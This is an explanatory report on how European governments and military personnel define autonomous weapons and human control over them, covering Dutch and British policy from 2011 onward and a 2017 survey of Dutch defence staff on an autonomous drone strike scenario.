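# What European military personnel think about autonomous weapons and human control

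## Weapon autonomy, human control and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used guns of roughly this kind for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer weapons can search an area for radars or vehicles and attack what they find. European governments say that people must keep control over such weapons. These people are mostly military personnel, such as the officer who decides to use the weapon, the operator who watches it and the staff who plan the attack. Only a few researchers have asked them how much autonomy they would accept and what they think control means. Their answers are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how these weapons work and what the law requires of the people who use them.

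### What counts as autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) identifies two "critical functions" at the centre of the debate, selecting a target and attacking it. The report is by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on public international law (CAVV). They give an aircraft that refuels itself in flight as an example of autonomy that raises no concern. A weapon is autonomous in the sense used here if it performs both critical functions by itself, however simple its electronics. This excludes a drone that flies and navigates alone but waits for a person to pick the target and fire.

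Beyond that point, the definitions differ. AIV/CAVV call a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack once it is under way, which excludes any weapon with a working stop button. Diplomats in Geneva, who discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), use a wider description. The working draft of their Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Norway's acting Judge Advocate General, writing in a personal capacity in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018), preferred a narrower definition. She reserved the word for systems that can adapt to changed circumstances, and excluded missiles that search for a pre-programmed target by a fixed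 algorithm because they are predictable.

The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library and dives on a match. In 2015 AIV/CAVV named it as one of the few weapons in service that left the human out of the loop. The Norwegian definition excludes it. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), AIV/CAVV's successor to the 2015 report, lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous, although the two bodies say that they kept their old definition. So when an officer tells a researcher that she would never accept an autonomous weapon, she may or may not be ruling out the Harpy.

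The usual shorthand describes where the person stands during an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without a person approving or supervising that attack. This is coarse. "In the loop" covers an operator who finds a target, aims and fires, and equally an operator who presses a button to accept a target that a computer has put forward. AIV/CAVV dropped the loop terms in 2022, on the ground that they had not helped the international talks, and adopted a five-level scale that Noel Sharkey devised and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed further:

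1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The system suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. The system selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, and nobody is involved after that.

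The first three levels all count as "in the loop", though the operator has far more to think about at level 1 than at level 3.

In 2015 AIV/CAVV distinguished between two loops. In the narrow loop, a weapon selects and engages a particular target. In the wider loop of military targeting, people set objectives, choose the weapon, plan its use and estimate the harm to civilians. On this view, a commander who is "out of the loop" is outside only the narrow one, and has still decided the type of target, the area and the time.

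### One gun at three settings

The Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun system that defends warships against missiles at short range, illustrates these degrees. Janes, the defence publisher, describes a seven-barrel 30 mm gun joined to a search radar and a tracking radar, with an electro-optical sensor and an operator console. According to NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper*, the system automatically detects, tracks and destroys missiles, then chooses the next target. It can track up to thirty targets and engage the four most urgent. It should be able to stop two missiles that come in low over the water and two more that follow five seconds later. AIV/CAVV class it as a weapon with a human on the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew could also make it wait for approval, or leave it to fire with nobody at the console.

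When the gun is set to wait for approval, it tracks an object but does not fire until the operator approves. The operator knows where the object is, how fast it is moving, whether it is heading for the ship, and perhaps what it looks like through the camera. The operator can refuse or take another look, but has little time. An object flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in twenty seconds, and tracking, deciding and shooting must all happen in that time. If four missiles arrive in two pairs, the operator has to approve four attacks almost at once. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), a study of weapons already in use, notes that air-defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. An operator who approves an attack that quickly may exercise very little judgement.

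Under supervision, the gun fires unless the operator stops it. The operator knows what kind of target it will attack and can follow the tracks on the screen, but does not choose the individual targets, and the gun may be shooting before the operator has decided whether it should. AIV/CAVV admit that the operator may stop the gun too late to prevent a wrong engagement. But stopping it can prevent the next one, and the operator can also shut down the gun after a software failure or a hack.

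Bode is less comfortable with this arrangement. Automation turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who have nothing useful to do for long stretches and must then act very quickly, using a system they only partly understand. She counts these difficulties among the factors in air-defence failures that brought down three airliners (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and in two cases of friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She picked these cases because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision fails, but they give reason to doubt that a person at the console is proof of human control.

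When the gun operates unsupervised, the only decision left to a person is whether to switch it on. The captain then knows what type of object it will shoot at, in which sector and for how long, and roughly what other traffic is nearby, but nothing about the particular object that will appear an hour later. The captain can make changes only beforehand, by narrowing the sector, tightening the criteria, shortening the period, or not activating the gun at all because a rescue helicopter is due. AIV/CAVV describe this as moving the real decision to an earlier stage. They infer that a commander must know how likely the system is to misinterpret its sensor data and whether its parameters could allow attacks on false targets.

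The Goalkeeper uses the same gun, radars and software in every setting, but the settings differ in when a person last exercises judgement and how much that person knows at the time. The risk to civilians also depends on the surroundings. An unsupervised Goalkeeper far out at sea may endanger fewer civilians than a supervised one beside a busy harbour. The criteria that AIV/CAVV proposed in 2022 reflect this. They would allow more autonomy against incoming projectiles, for short periods, in small areas and away from civilians, and less where the weapon uses lethal force against people. Sources unsurprisingly classify the Goalkeeper on Dutch frigates differently. Janes calls it "fully autonomous", while AIV/CAVV call it semi-autonomous.

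### What the law requires of the people involved

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, contains no special rule on autonomous weapons, so the general rules apply. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and forbids them to direct attacks at the latter. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

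A sensor cannot measure what is "excessive" or what counts as an "advantage". In *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, the Norwegian Judge Advocate General points out that both depend on the purpose of the operation, and that the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the circumstances. A computer may well be better than a staff officer at predicting whether a munition will hit an airfield, but judging how much the airfield matters to the campaign is a different sort of task. She concludes that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, and that where it should take place is still an open question.

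Lawyers still disagree about whether users must complete the legal checks on a strike before they activate an autonomous weapon. According to Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that machines may not make legal determinations, so users must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the specific object under attack. A commander can settle in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. If the weapon selects its own target, only the weapon can make this last check, so nobody can complete the verification at activation.

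He sees three ways to handle the legal decisions that remain. The system can hand them back to a person before it fires, which gives up the speed that made it attractive. Its designers can leave them to the machine, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or they can program it to call off any attack that might harm civilians or civilian objects, which will make it useless in many places.

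Sari seems right about the structure of the duty, since there is nothing to verify until a target has appeared. How much this matters depends heavily on the target. Few civilian objects resemble a missile skimming the waves towards a warship, so the Goalkeeper's share of the checking is small and fairly safe. For a weapon that searches for vehicles on a road, the machine's share is most of the problem. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to ban those that target people. AIV/CAVV reject the ban on targeting people because they can imagine situations in which the risk to civilians would be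 minimal. The draft before the Geneva experts in August 2026 contained neither limit. The review conference that November ended without a firm commitment to rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A weapon should pass a weapon review before it reaches any commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the Netherlands, a committee of military members and defence officials advises the minister on this. The Dutch government publishes the committee's recommendations, though the treaty does not oblige states to share their results. A review can establish that a gun like the Goalkeeper is capable of lawful use, but not whether a captain should switch it on in a particular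 strait with ferries nearby.

The commander makes that judgement and bears much of the blame if it is wrong. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, as AIV/CAVV summarised it in 2022, superiors are criminally liable if they had effective control over their subordinates, knew what those subordinates were doing, and failed to prevent or punish the crime. Commanders can also be liable for recklessness if they knowingly activate a weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably predict. Nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable malfunction, but military law still holds the commander responsible and allows disciplinary measures. Operators who exercise little control in the final phase of an attack may lack the intent that a conviction normally requires. AIV/CAVV accept that in some cases everyone will have done their job properly and no individual will be liable, leaving the state responsible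 for the harm.

### Where control can be exercised

"Meaningful human control", a phrase that non-governmental organisations brought into the debate, is the requirement that people still understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. The phrase has no agreed definition, and much of the disagreement is about the stage at which people should exercise control.

Humans can control an autonomous weapon through its design, when engineers and testers decide what the software accepts as a match, what the console displays, and whether the weapon shuts itself off if it leaves its permitted area or exceeds its time limit. A commander can also exercise control when deploying the weapon, by choosing it for a particular task and setting its targets, area and duration. In each attack, an operator can approve the shot, or supervise the weapon and override it if necessary. AIV/CAVV want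 some human control at every stage, from development and procurement to the operator's conduct, and argue that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process control has to come. The Geneva draft of 2026 also contained measures for human judgement and control and requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments, and the ICRC asked states to keep both.

Control at one stage does not make up for its absence at another. Careful design does not stop a captain from deploying the gun in the wrong waters, and an operator with two seconds to veto a shot cannot correct a badly built target library. People use the word "control" for all of these stages, so they can agree that humans should stay in control of weapons and still disagree about a particular weapon. An officer who thinks control means approving every shot would have to object to a Goalkeeper on automatic, while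 a ministry that thinks control lies in the decision to deploy can buy the same gun and sincerely say that it is under human control.

### What surveys and interviews can establish

Researchers have used three kinds of study to examine that "yes" answer more closely. One is the scenario survey, in which respondents read a short description of a military situation and judge it. If the researchers vary one detail, such as whether a person or a machine selects the target, and assign the versions at random, they can measure how much that detail changes people's judgement. The survey does not measure what respondents would do on a real ship under attack, and the result may not apply to situations that the scenario left out.

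An attitude survey asks people how far they agree with general statements. It can show how opinions vary within a group and, if the sample is large and well chosen, how groups differ. It reveals less about how respondents interpret the statements. Two people may both strongly agree with a statement about human control while one is thinking of pulling the trigger and the other of the procurement contract.

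In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer brings a fixed list of topics but can ask follow-up questions, so an officer can explain what supervising a weapon would involve, who would do it and where it would fail. One or two dozen such interviews can uncover reasons and practical obstacles that no questionnaire designer anticipated, but they cannot show how common a view is in an army.

The European evidence comes from a few small studies that used different questions. Some questions were about autonomous weapons in general, and others were about one machine in one situation. Respondents ranged from cadets to staff officers, and some were civilian employees of a defence ministry. Any differences between Dutch and Estonian answers may be due as much to the wording of the questions as to the country.

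## Dutch and British rules on human control, 2011 to 2018

Before researchers published the first survey of Dutch defence staff, the Dutch and British governments had both promised to keep weapons under human control, but they meant different things by it. Dutch ministers held that people exercised control mainly when they decided to deploy a weapon, and accepted that the weapon might then select and attack targets by itself. British ministers said that a person authorised every release of weapons, but under their doctrine the word "autonomous" applied only to machines that nobody had yet built.

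### The phrase "meaningful human control"

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned systems. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It said this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law and obeyed the rules of engagement. The ministry added that testing such software would be slow and extremely expensive, and that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

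A British non-governmental organisation set these two statements side by side a few weeks later, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). (The group has the same name as the treaty article on weapon reviews.) It welcomed the minister's promise but thought it close to meaningless until the government said what counted as control. It asked for a commitment to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements:

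- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason why any object has been suggested as a target.
- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36 argued that one attack could include several objects, but that human control would cease to be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. The group added that somebody always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, and "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

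Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff returned to the concept of meaningful human control in a briefing for the Geneva talks of April 2016. Their presentation *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), which includes the briefing, bases the concept on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control over the attack.

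The second premise makes the concept more demanding than a rule that a human must be in the loop. A Goalkeeper operator who approves four shots in a few seconds, without time to think, would meet that rule but probably fall short of the concept. Roff and Moyes also observed that the concept's details had been left open to encourage agreement. This helped the phrase spread, but it also let governments adopt it and supply the details themselves.

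### The Dutch report of October 2015

The Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked for advice in April 2015, noting that opinions on meaningful human control differed widely. Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general, chaired the joint committee of AIV/CAVV, and a retired major general served as corresponding adviser. The four outside experts the committee consulted were a programme director from the Dutch peace organisation PAX and three researchers. Its list of experts included no serving operator of the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air-defence missile, the two highly automatic systems the ministers had mentioned in their request.

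Under the committee's definition of an autonomous weapon, people set the criteria that targets must match and decide to deploy the weapon, but nobody can stop an attack once it is under way. AIV/CAVV used a different term, "fully autonomous", for a machine that made its own rules and chose targets nobody had programmed. They thought such a machine was unlikely for several decades and could not see why a state would want one.

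They placed human control in NATO's targeting process, which has six steps. In the first three, commanders set objectives, and their staff develop and rank targets and then match weapons to them. In the fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. The fifth covers detailed planning and the attack itself, and in the sixth the results are assessed. Each step involves legal judgements. Staff apply the rule of distinction when they draw up the target list, and they mark hospitals and embassies as places not to be struck. They estimate civilian harm in detail before the commander assigns a weapon. Someone activates the autonomous weapon only in the fifth step. By then people have made most of the judgements the law requires, but about a category of target and an area rather than a particular object.

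AIV/CAVV took its three components of meaningful human control from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The first is that people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that the attack will be lawful. The third is that the weapon has been designed and tested under realistic conditions and its users are properly trained. These components overlap with Article 36's list on information but omit its requirement that a person start each attack. The committee noted that Article 36 focused on individual attacks, but said that any evaluation should look at the whole targeting process, so the Dutch standard did not require a person to approve each attack.

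Some campaigners wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. AIV/CAVV replied that people had used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons could be redirected or called off in flight. This is a fair answer to the demand for complete information, but it is weaker as a defence of autonomous weapons, because a person aims a catapult and knows what it is meant to hit.

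### What Dutch ministers accepted

The cabinet adopted nearly all of this in March 2016. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, foreign and defence ministers Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) accepted the definition, the requirement of meaningful human control and the view that no new law was needed. They agreed that autonomous weapons under such control could have a place in the Dutch armed forces. They rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance but thought a moratorium was unfeasible. They also promised to state, whenever they bought a weapon with autonomous functions, that the review committee had checked it against international law.

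Members of parliament then asked how much autonomy this allowed. The *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, records their questions and the ministers' answers. The Socialist Party asked whether people had to be in control at the moment of selection and attack. The ministers said no. They said that weapons that selected and attacked targets already existed, and that what mattered was that people weighed the decision carefully beforehand and that the commander could account for it afterwards. The liberal party D66 asked whether it must always be possible to intervene after deployment. The ministers again said no, since the definition assumed that nobody could. They said the weapon could in principle perform the critical functions alone if its use was lawful and people had enough control before and after those functions.

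Yet when the green party GroenLinks asked about weapons that attack repeatedly, the ministers replied that there must be meaningful human control over every attack. The two positions are compatible if control over an attack does not require approval of that attack. They are easy to reconcile for a Harpy, which dives once and is destroyed, because each launch leads to at most one attack and the commander can consider that attack before launching. They are harder to reconcile for an armed drone that can strike repeatedly. The ministers said only that several attacks by one weapon were essentially the same as several attacks by several weapons. They did not explain how a single decision to deploy a weapon would give anyone control over its later attacks.

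PAX objected to the whole approach. According to PAX's *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016), the ministers were satisfied if a person influenced the programming, the choice of targets and the moment of activation. PAX wanted people to keep direct control over selecting and attacking targets. D66 raised PAX's practical worry with the ministers that criteria set in advance can soon be out of date in a fast-moving war, which puts civilians at risk. The ministers replied that the commander must consider this, including whether there were enough safeguards for civilians if circumstances changed quickly. They added that very few situations would pass that test with the technology of the time.

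This reply restricts the use of autonomous weapons considerably, but it relies on the commander foreseeing that the situation may change. If a convoy of refugees takes an unexpected road after the launch, the commander may have done everything the ministers asked and still be unable to stop the attack. The Red Cross had similar doubts, and the ministers quoted its view that control during development and deployment might not make up for minimal or no control while the weapon was operating. They said they understood this reservation, but they took it as a reason for restraint rather than for a different rule.

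The rule lasted for several years. Shortly before the advisers updated their report in 2021, the government told the Tweede Kamer that its position was still based largely on the 2015 advice. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) responded to the update for a later cabinet.

### The British definition

British doctrine set a much higher threshold for autonomy. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Systems below that threshold were classed as automated. In the prize-winning essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Beldon (2015), a wing commander in the Royal Air Force, applied this definition to existing weapons. He considered loitering munitions and the Phalanx, a ship's gun comparable to the Goalkeeper, automated because people had programmed them to respond within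 precise limits to conditions defined in advance. This was his own reading, not an official classification, but it follows quite directly from the definition.

The Dutch and British definitions classified the Harpy, a loitering munition, differently, even though human control over it is the same under both. A commander might launch a Harpy to clear a safe route for aircraft through an area covered by enemy air-defence radars. Nobody chooses which radar it attacks and nobody can call off the attack, so it was autonomous under the Dutch definition. Under the British definition, an autonomous weapon would have to understand that the commander wants a safe route and work out for itself whether to destroy the radars, jam them or send the aircraft another way. The Harpy only follows a rule to attack when it detects a matching radar signal, so the British definition classed it as automated.

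The Goalkeeper was not autonomous under either definition, but for different reasons. The Dutch excluded it because its crew can stop it. The British definition would exclude it because it follows fixed rules, even if the crew could not stop it.

Each government's definition affected what it was promising. Dutch ministers told parliament that they had chosen one that covered existing weapons because studying control over these would show what to require of future ones. When they said that the Netherlands had no autonomous weapons and no plans to acquire any, they were ruling out weapons that a defence ministry could already buy. The British government likewise said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. On Beldon's reading, it could have bought Harpies without contradicting that statement.

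In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, later evidence to a parliamentary committee, Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, complained that Britain's definition seemed to cover only weapons run by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in future. He wanted Britain to move closer to the American and Red Cross definitions, which depend only on whether the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. He pointed out that the Harpy keeps to a set area and time limit but is apparently not designed to call off its dive if people unexpectedly come near the target radar. PAX's *Keeping Control* (2021) warned more generally that European states' different definitions could lead to misinterpretation.

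British ministers answered their critics mostly by describing what the armed forces did. In a parliamentary answer quoted in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, Lord Astor said that a human assessed every target and authorised every weapon release in British operations. In a very small number of cases a human did not acquire the target, but still had to authorise the release. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Dutch rule, because it puts a human in the loop for every attack. It is hard to reconcile with the use of a Phalanx in automatic mode, which detects and engages missiles by itself, unless switching on the gun counts as authorising all its shots. Lord Astor also gave an assurance that no planned "offensive" system would attack without a human in the decision-making process, but this did not cover guns like the Phalanx.

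Campaigners kept asking for a definition of control. Philip Hammond, then Foreign Secretary, agreed that the government should reflect on how to develop and explain its policy, but UNA-UK, a charity that had written to him, found the government still unconvinced by meaningful human control. In 2016 Article 36 asked, in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, for an explanation of how human control worked in the weapons Britain already had. In January 2017 a Foreign Office official restated the commitment to human control in a letter reprinted in Article 36's *UK government*. The ministry issued a new policy in 2022, but critics such as Enemark still disputed the definition.

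Beldon doubted that the policy could last. He accepted that in 2015 a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, but questioned whether this should remain so once machines could make such decisions better. He argued that people in combat are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful, and that a machine without these weaknesses might obey the law more reliably. He was one officer writing for an essay competition, so his essay is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought, but it shows that a serving officer could understand the ministry's policy and disagree with it in print.

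## The first survey of Dutch defence personnel, 2017 to 2019

Dutch ministers settled their rules on autonomous weapons in 2016, apparently without surveying the staff who would have to apply them. A year later, an army officer surveyed 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence for her master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2017). She asked them to judge a drone strike that killed five children. Some read that a person operated the drone, and others read that it was autonomous. On average, those who read about the autonomous drone trusted it less, worried about it more and thought it showed less respect for human dignity. But Verdiesen did not ask how much autonomy respondents would accept or what human control should involve, so their answers bear on Dutch policy only indirectly.

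Ilse Verdiesen was a major in the Royal Netherlands Army, which posted her to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for five months to work with the group behind the Moral Machine, a website on which about three million people had judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Virginia Dignum and Filippo Santoni de Sio supervised her thesis at Delft University of Technology. EuroISME, a European society for military ethics, chose it as its thesis of the year for 2018 and published it as Verdiesen (2020). *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reported part of the same data and added a sample of civilians.

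### From values to a questionnaire

The thesis follows a method called value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed in the early 1990s. Engineers who use it consider moral values such as privacy, safety or accountability from the start of a design, instead of leaving ethics to the product's users. They work back and forth between three kinds of investigation. The conceptual part identifies who will use the technology, who will be affected by it, and which values are at stake for both groups. In the empirical part, researchers question or observe these people. The technical part examines which features of a design support or hinder the values.

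Boshuijzen-van Burken's (2023) introduction to the method for autonomous weapons uses the safety catch on a firearm as an example. On some rifles the catch is a separate lever that the soldier has to move before firing, while on some pistols it is part of the trigger. Both designs prevent accidental shots, but the pistol's also removes a short delay, which may make it less safe for the person it is pointed at. Designers therefore have to ask whose safety they mean. For an armed drone, they would have to consider both the soldiers it protects and the families living under it. Verdiesen studied defence staff and the general public because she could reach them, and did not attempt a full analysis of the people affected.

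She gave an example of how a value could become part of a specification. Accountability might require that people can see how a weapon reached its decision. Engineers could make the weapon display the options it considered, the expected civilian harm of each, and the sensor images it relied on.

To find out which values to measure, Verdiesen first ran a short online survey in March and April 2017, shared through social media and the MIT lab. Of the 69 participants, 57 completed it. They ranked four values from medical ethics by how well these applied to autonomous weapons, putting avoiding harm first, followed by doing good, justice and autonomy. From a list of sixteen general values, they most often picked security, intelligence, responsibility, justice and social order. When asked to add a value of their own, they most often named accountability and effectiveness.

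Verdiesen then interviewed six experts. Two were Dutch officers, one at army headquarters and one at the ministry's headquarters. The others were the AI researcher Toby Walsh, Peter Asaro of the campaign against killer robots, Miriam Struyk of PAX, and Michael Horowitz. The Dutch government's advisers had adopted Horowitz's components of meaningful human control in 2015. Each expert chose three photographs in advance and explained what value they represented. She and a second researcher coded the transcripts separately, compared their results and arrived at a list of 22 values. Several were about control: being in control, meaningful human control, being able to intervene at all times, and being able to recall the weapon. Respondents to the online survey had also named control.

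None of these became a measure in the main survey. Verdiesen and two colleagues chose the final list by discussion, which she later listed as a weakness of the thesis, noting that they had included harm but not control. This is a serious gap for anyone studying what defence staff thought about human control, especially since the experts had more or less suggested the questions to ask.

Two pilot studies tested the wording on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people, mostly in the United States, do small tasks for pay. In the first, 510 people each read one of ten versions of a drone strike scenario. Support for the drone fell sharply when bystanders died, but depended little on whether a person or a machine was in charge. Respondents tended to blame the commander if the drone had followed instructions the commander had programmed, and the drone if it had deliberated by itself.

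The second pilot had 709 respondents and fourteen versions. Some versions described the autonomous drone as able to learn from its mistakes or as sometimes unpredictable. A human operator scored higher on respect for human dignity than the autonomous drone in every version except one, in which the drone had been trained on a large data set and understood its mission. This is a single result from a pilot, but it suggests that people may judge respect for dignity partly by how competent they think the weapon is.

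Verdiesen asked about the commander's blame, harm and trustworthiness in both pilot studies. She dropped these questions from the main survey because she did not understand the pattern of answers well enough.

### The strike near Mosul

In the main scenario, a convoy is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, and the commander has ordered an armed drone to protect it. Three miles from the camp, a vehicle approaches at high speed from behind a mountain range. It contains four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and the driver is a known member of an insurgent group. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

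Respondents read one of three versions. In the human-operated version, a person controls the drone remotely, detects the vehicle and identifies the driver. In the autonomous version, the drone does this by itself, and the text doesn't describe how it decides. The deliberating version adds to the autonomous one that the drone independently weighs the pros and cons of several options and decides to attack. Everything else stays the same, including the nine deaths. Verdiesen had calculated that about 200 respondents would be enough for three versions. She used only the bad outcome because the pilot studies had shown the clearest effects there.

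The thesis adopts the definition from the 2015 Dutch report, but respondents saw a shorter one, which described a weapon that "once launched will select and engage targets without further human intervention". This version leaves out the criteria that people set for targets, which were a large part of what Dutch ministers meant by control.

After reading the scenario, respondents rated nine statements on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The statements referred to "the drone" even in the human-operated version, so some respondents may have had the operator in mind while others thought only of the machine.

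### Who answered

Verdiesen emailed an anonymous link to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on, and posted a notice on the army's internal website. She received 327 responses over 16 days in June 2017. She removed incomplete responses and those from people who failed an attention check that required them to set a slider to 40. This left 239 responses, 227 of them from men. Because she was not allowed to record addresses, she could not tell whether anyone had answered twice or forwarded the link outside the ministry.

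The thesis and the body of *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* show that 149 respondents were military and 90 were civilians employed by the ministry, although the article's abstract describes the sample as military personnel. Verdiesen kept the civilians because she thought 149 people too few for a robust analysis. They made up more than a third of the sample, and she did not report the two groups separately for the nine measures.

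The second sample, reported only in the article, had 294 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 168 of them men. They are best treated as online workers, many of them probably American, rather than as the Dutch public. Verdiesen and colleagues warn that neither sample is representative and that the two cannot be compared directly.

The survey software was supposed to spread respondents evenly over the three versions, but the human-operated version had 64 respondents, the deliberating version 79 and the autonomous version 96. If each version had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Verdiesen suggests that the software may have been faulty, or that people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons may have given up when they got a human-operated drone. A software fault would do little harm. But if people gave up, the groups differed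 before they answered any questions, and part of the difference in their scores may come from who stayed.

### Scores on the nine measures

The article gives average scores for four of the measures and describes the results for the other five in words. Where the table lists three numbers together, they are the averages for the human-operated, autonomous and deliberating versions, in that order.

| Measure | Statement | Defence staff | Online workers |
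|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36, 28, 24 | 29, 31, 31 |
| Anxiety | The drone's actions worry me | 53, 67, 72 | 58, 66, 70 |
| Trust | The drone can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41, 30, 30 | 43, 40, 42 |
| Blame | The drone is to blame | 23, 15, 18 | 29, 49, 50 |
| Confidence | I am confident that it will act correctly in future | Higher for human-operated | About equal |
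| Support | I support the military use of such drones | Higher for human-operated | Higher for human-operated |
| Harm | The drone's actions caused harm | About equal | About equal |
| Expectations | The drone acted as I expected | About equal | About equal |
| Fairness | The drone's actions are fair | About equal | About equal |

Defence staff rated the human-operated drone better than the autonomous ones on dignity, anxiety, trust, confidence and support. Verdiesen reports that all five differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the type of drone had no effect. Telling respondents that the drone deliberated made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

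She had registered her analysis of these measures in advance as exploratory. Nine measures and three versions allow 27 comparisons, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. Five results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, but they are not five independent findings, because the statements on trust and confidence measure almost the same thing.

Verdiesen found no significant difference in how fair staff considered the drones or how well the drones matched their expectations. Her conclusion that staff considered them equal in both respects is slightly too strong, because groups of 64 to 96 people can easily miss a modest difference. Still, the fairness and harm scores differed little, while the other scores differed quite a lot. Respondents do not seem to have judged this strike much more harshly because a machine carried it out, but they were less willing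 to rely on the machine next time.

Only the defence sample thought that autonomous weapons were less respectful of human dignity. The online workers gave the autonomous drones 31 for respecting dignity and the human-operated one 29, so the abstract is also misleading when it attributes this view to both samples.

The blame scores surprised the researchers. Defence staff blamed the autonomous drone less than the human-operated one, while online workers blamed it far more. Perhaps defence staff thought that a machine cannot be blamed and faulted whoever had sent it, but took "the drone" in the human-operated version to include its operator. The questions about the commander might have settled this, but they had been dropped from the survey. Verdiesen and colleagues write that their results support some of the concerns about autonomous weapons and human responsibility. This is hard to accept,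 because no statement in the final questionnaire was about human responsibility.

### Whether respondents saw a mind in the drone

The central question of Verdiesen's thesis was whether soldiers attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. In the psychological research she drew on, agency is the capacity to plan and act, and experiments have found that people attribute it to computers and robots. She expected soldiers to be an exception and to give the autonomous weapon no more agency than the drone, because they would see the weapon as a tool like any other, without mental states. This was the only hypothesis she registered before collecting the data.

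She measured perceived agency with four more statements on the same scale. The statements were that the drone thinks independently about what to do, decides independently whether its goal should be to eliminate the vehicle, chooses independently among various options, and decides independently whether to launch a plan of attack. Each respondent's agency score was the average of their four ratings.

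Contrary to the hypothesis, respondents attributed more agency to both the autonomous drone (p = 0.001) and the deliberating drone (p < 0.001) than to the human-operated one. The deliberating drone scored somewhat higher than the plain autonomous one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Verdiesen concluded that defence staff see autonomous weapons as more than a tool.

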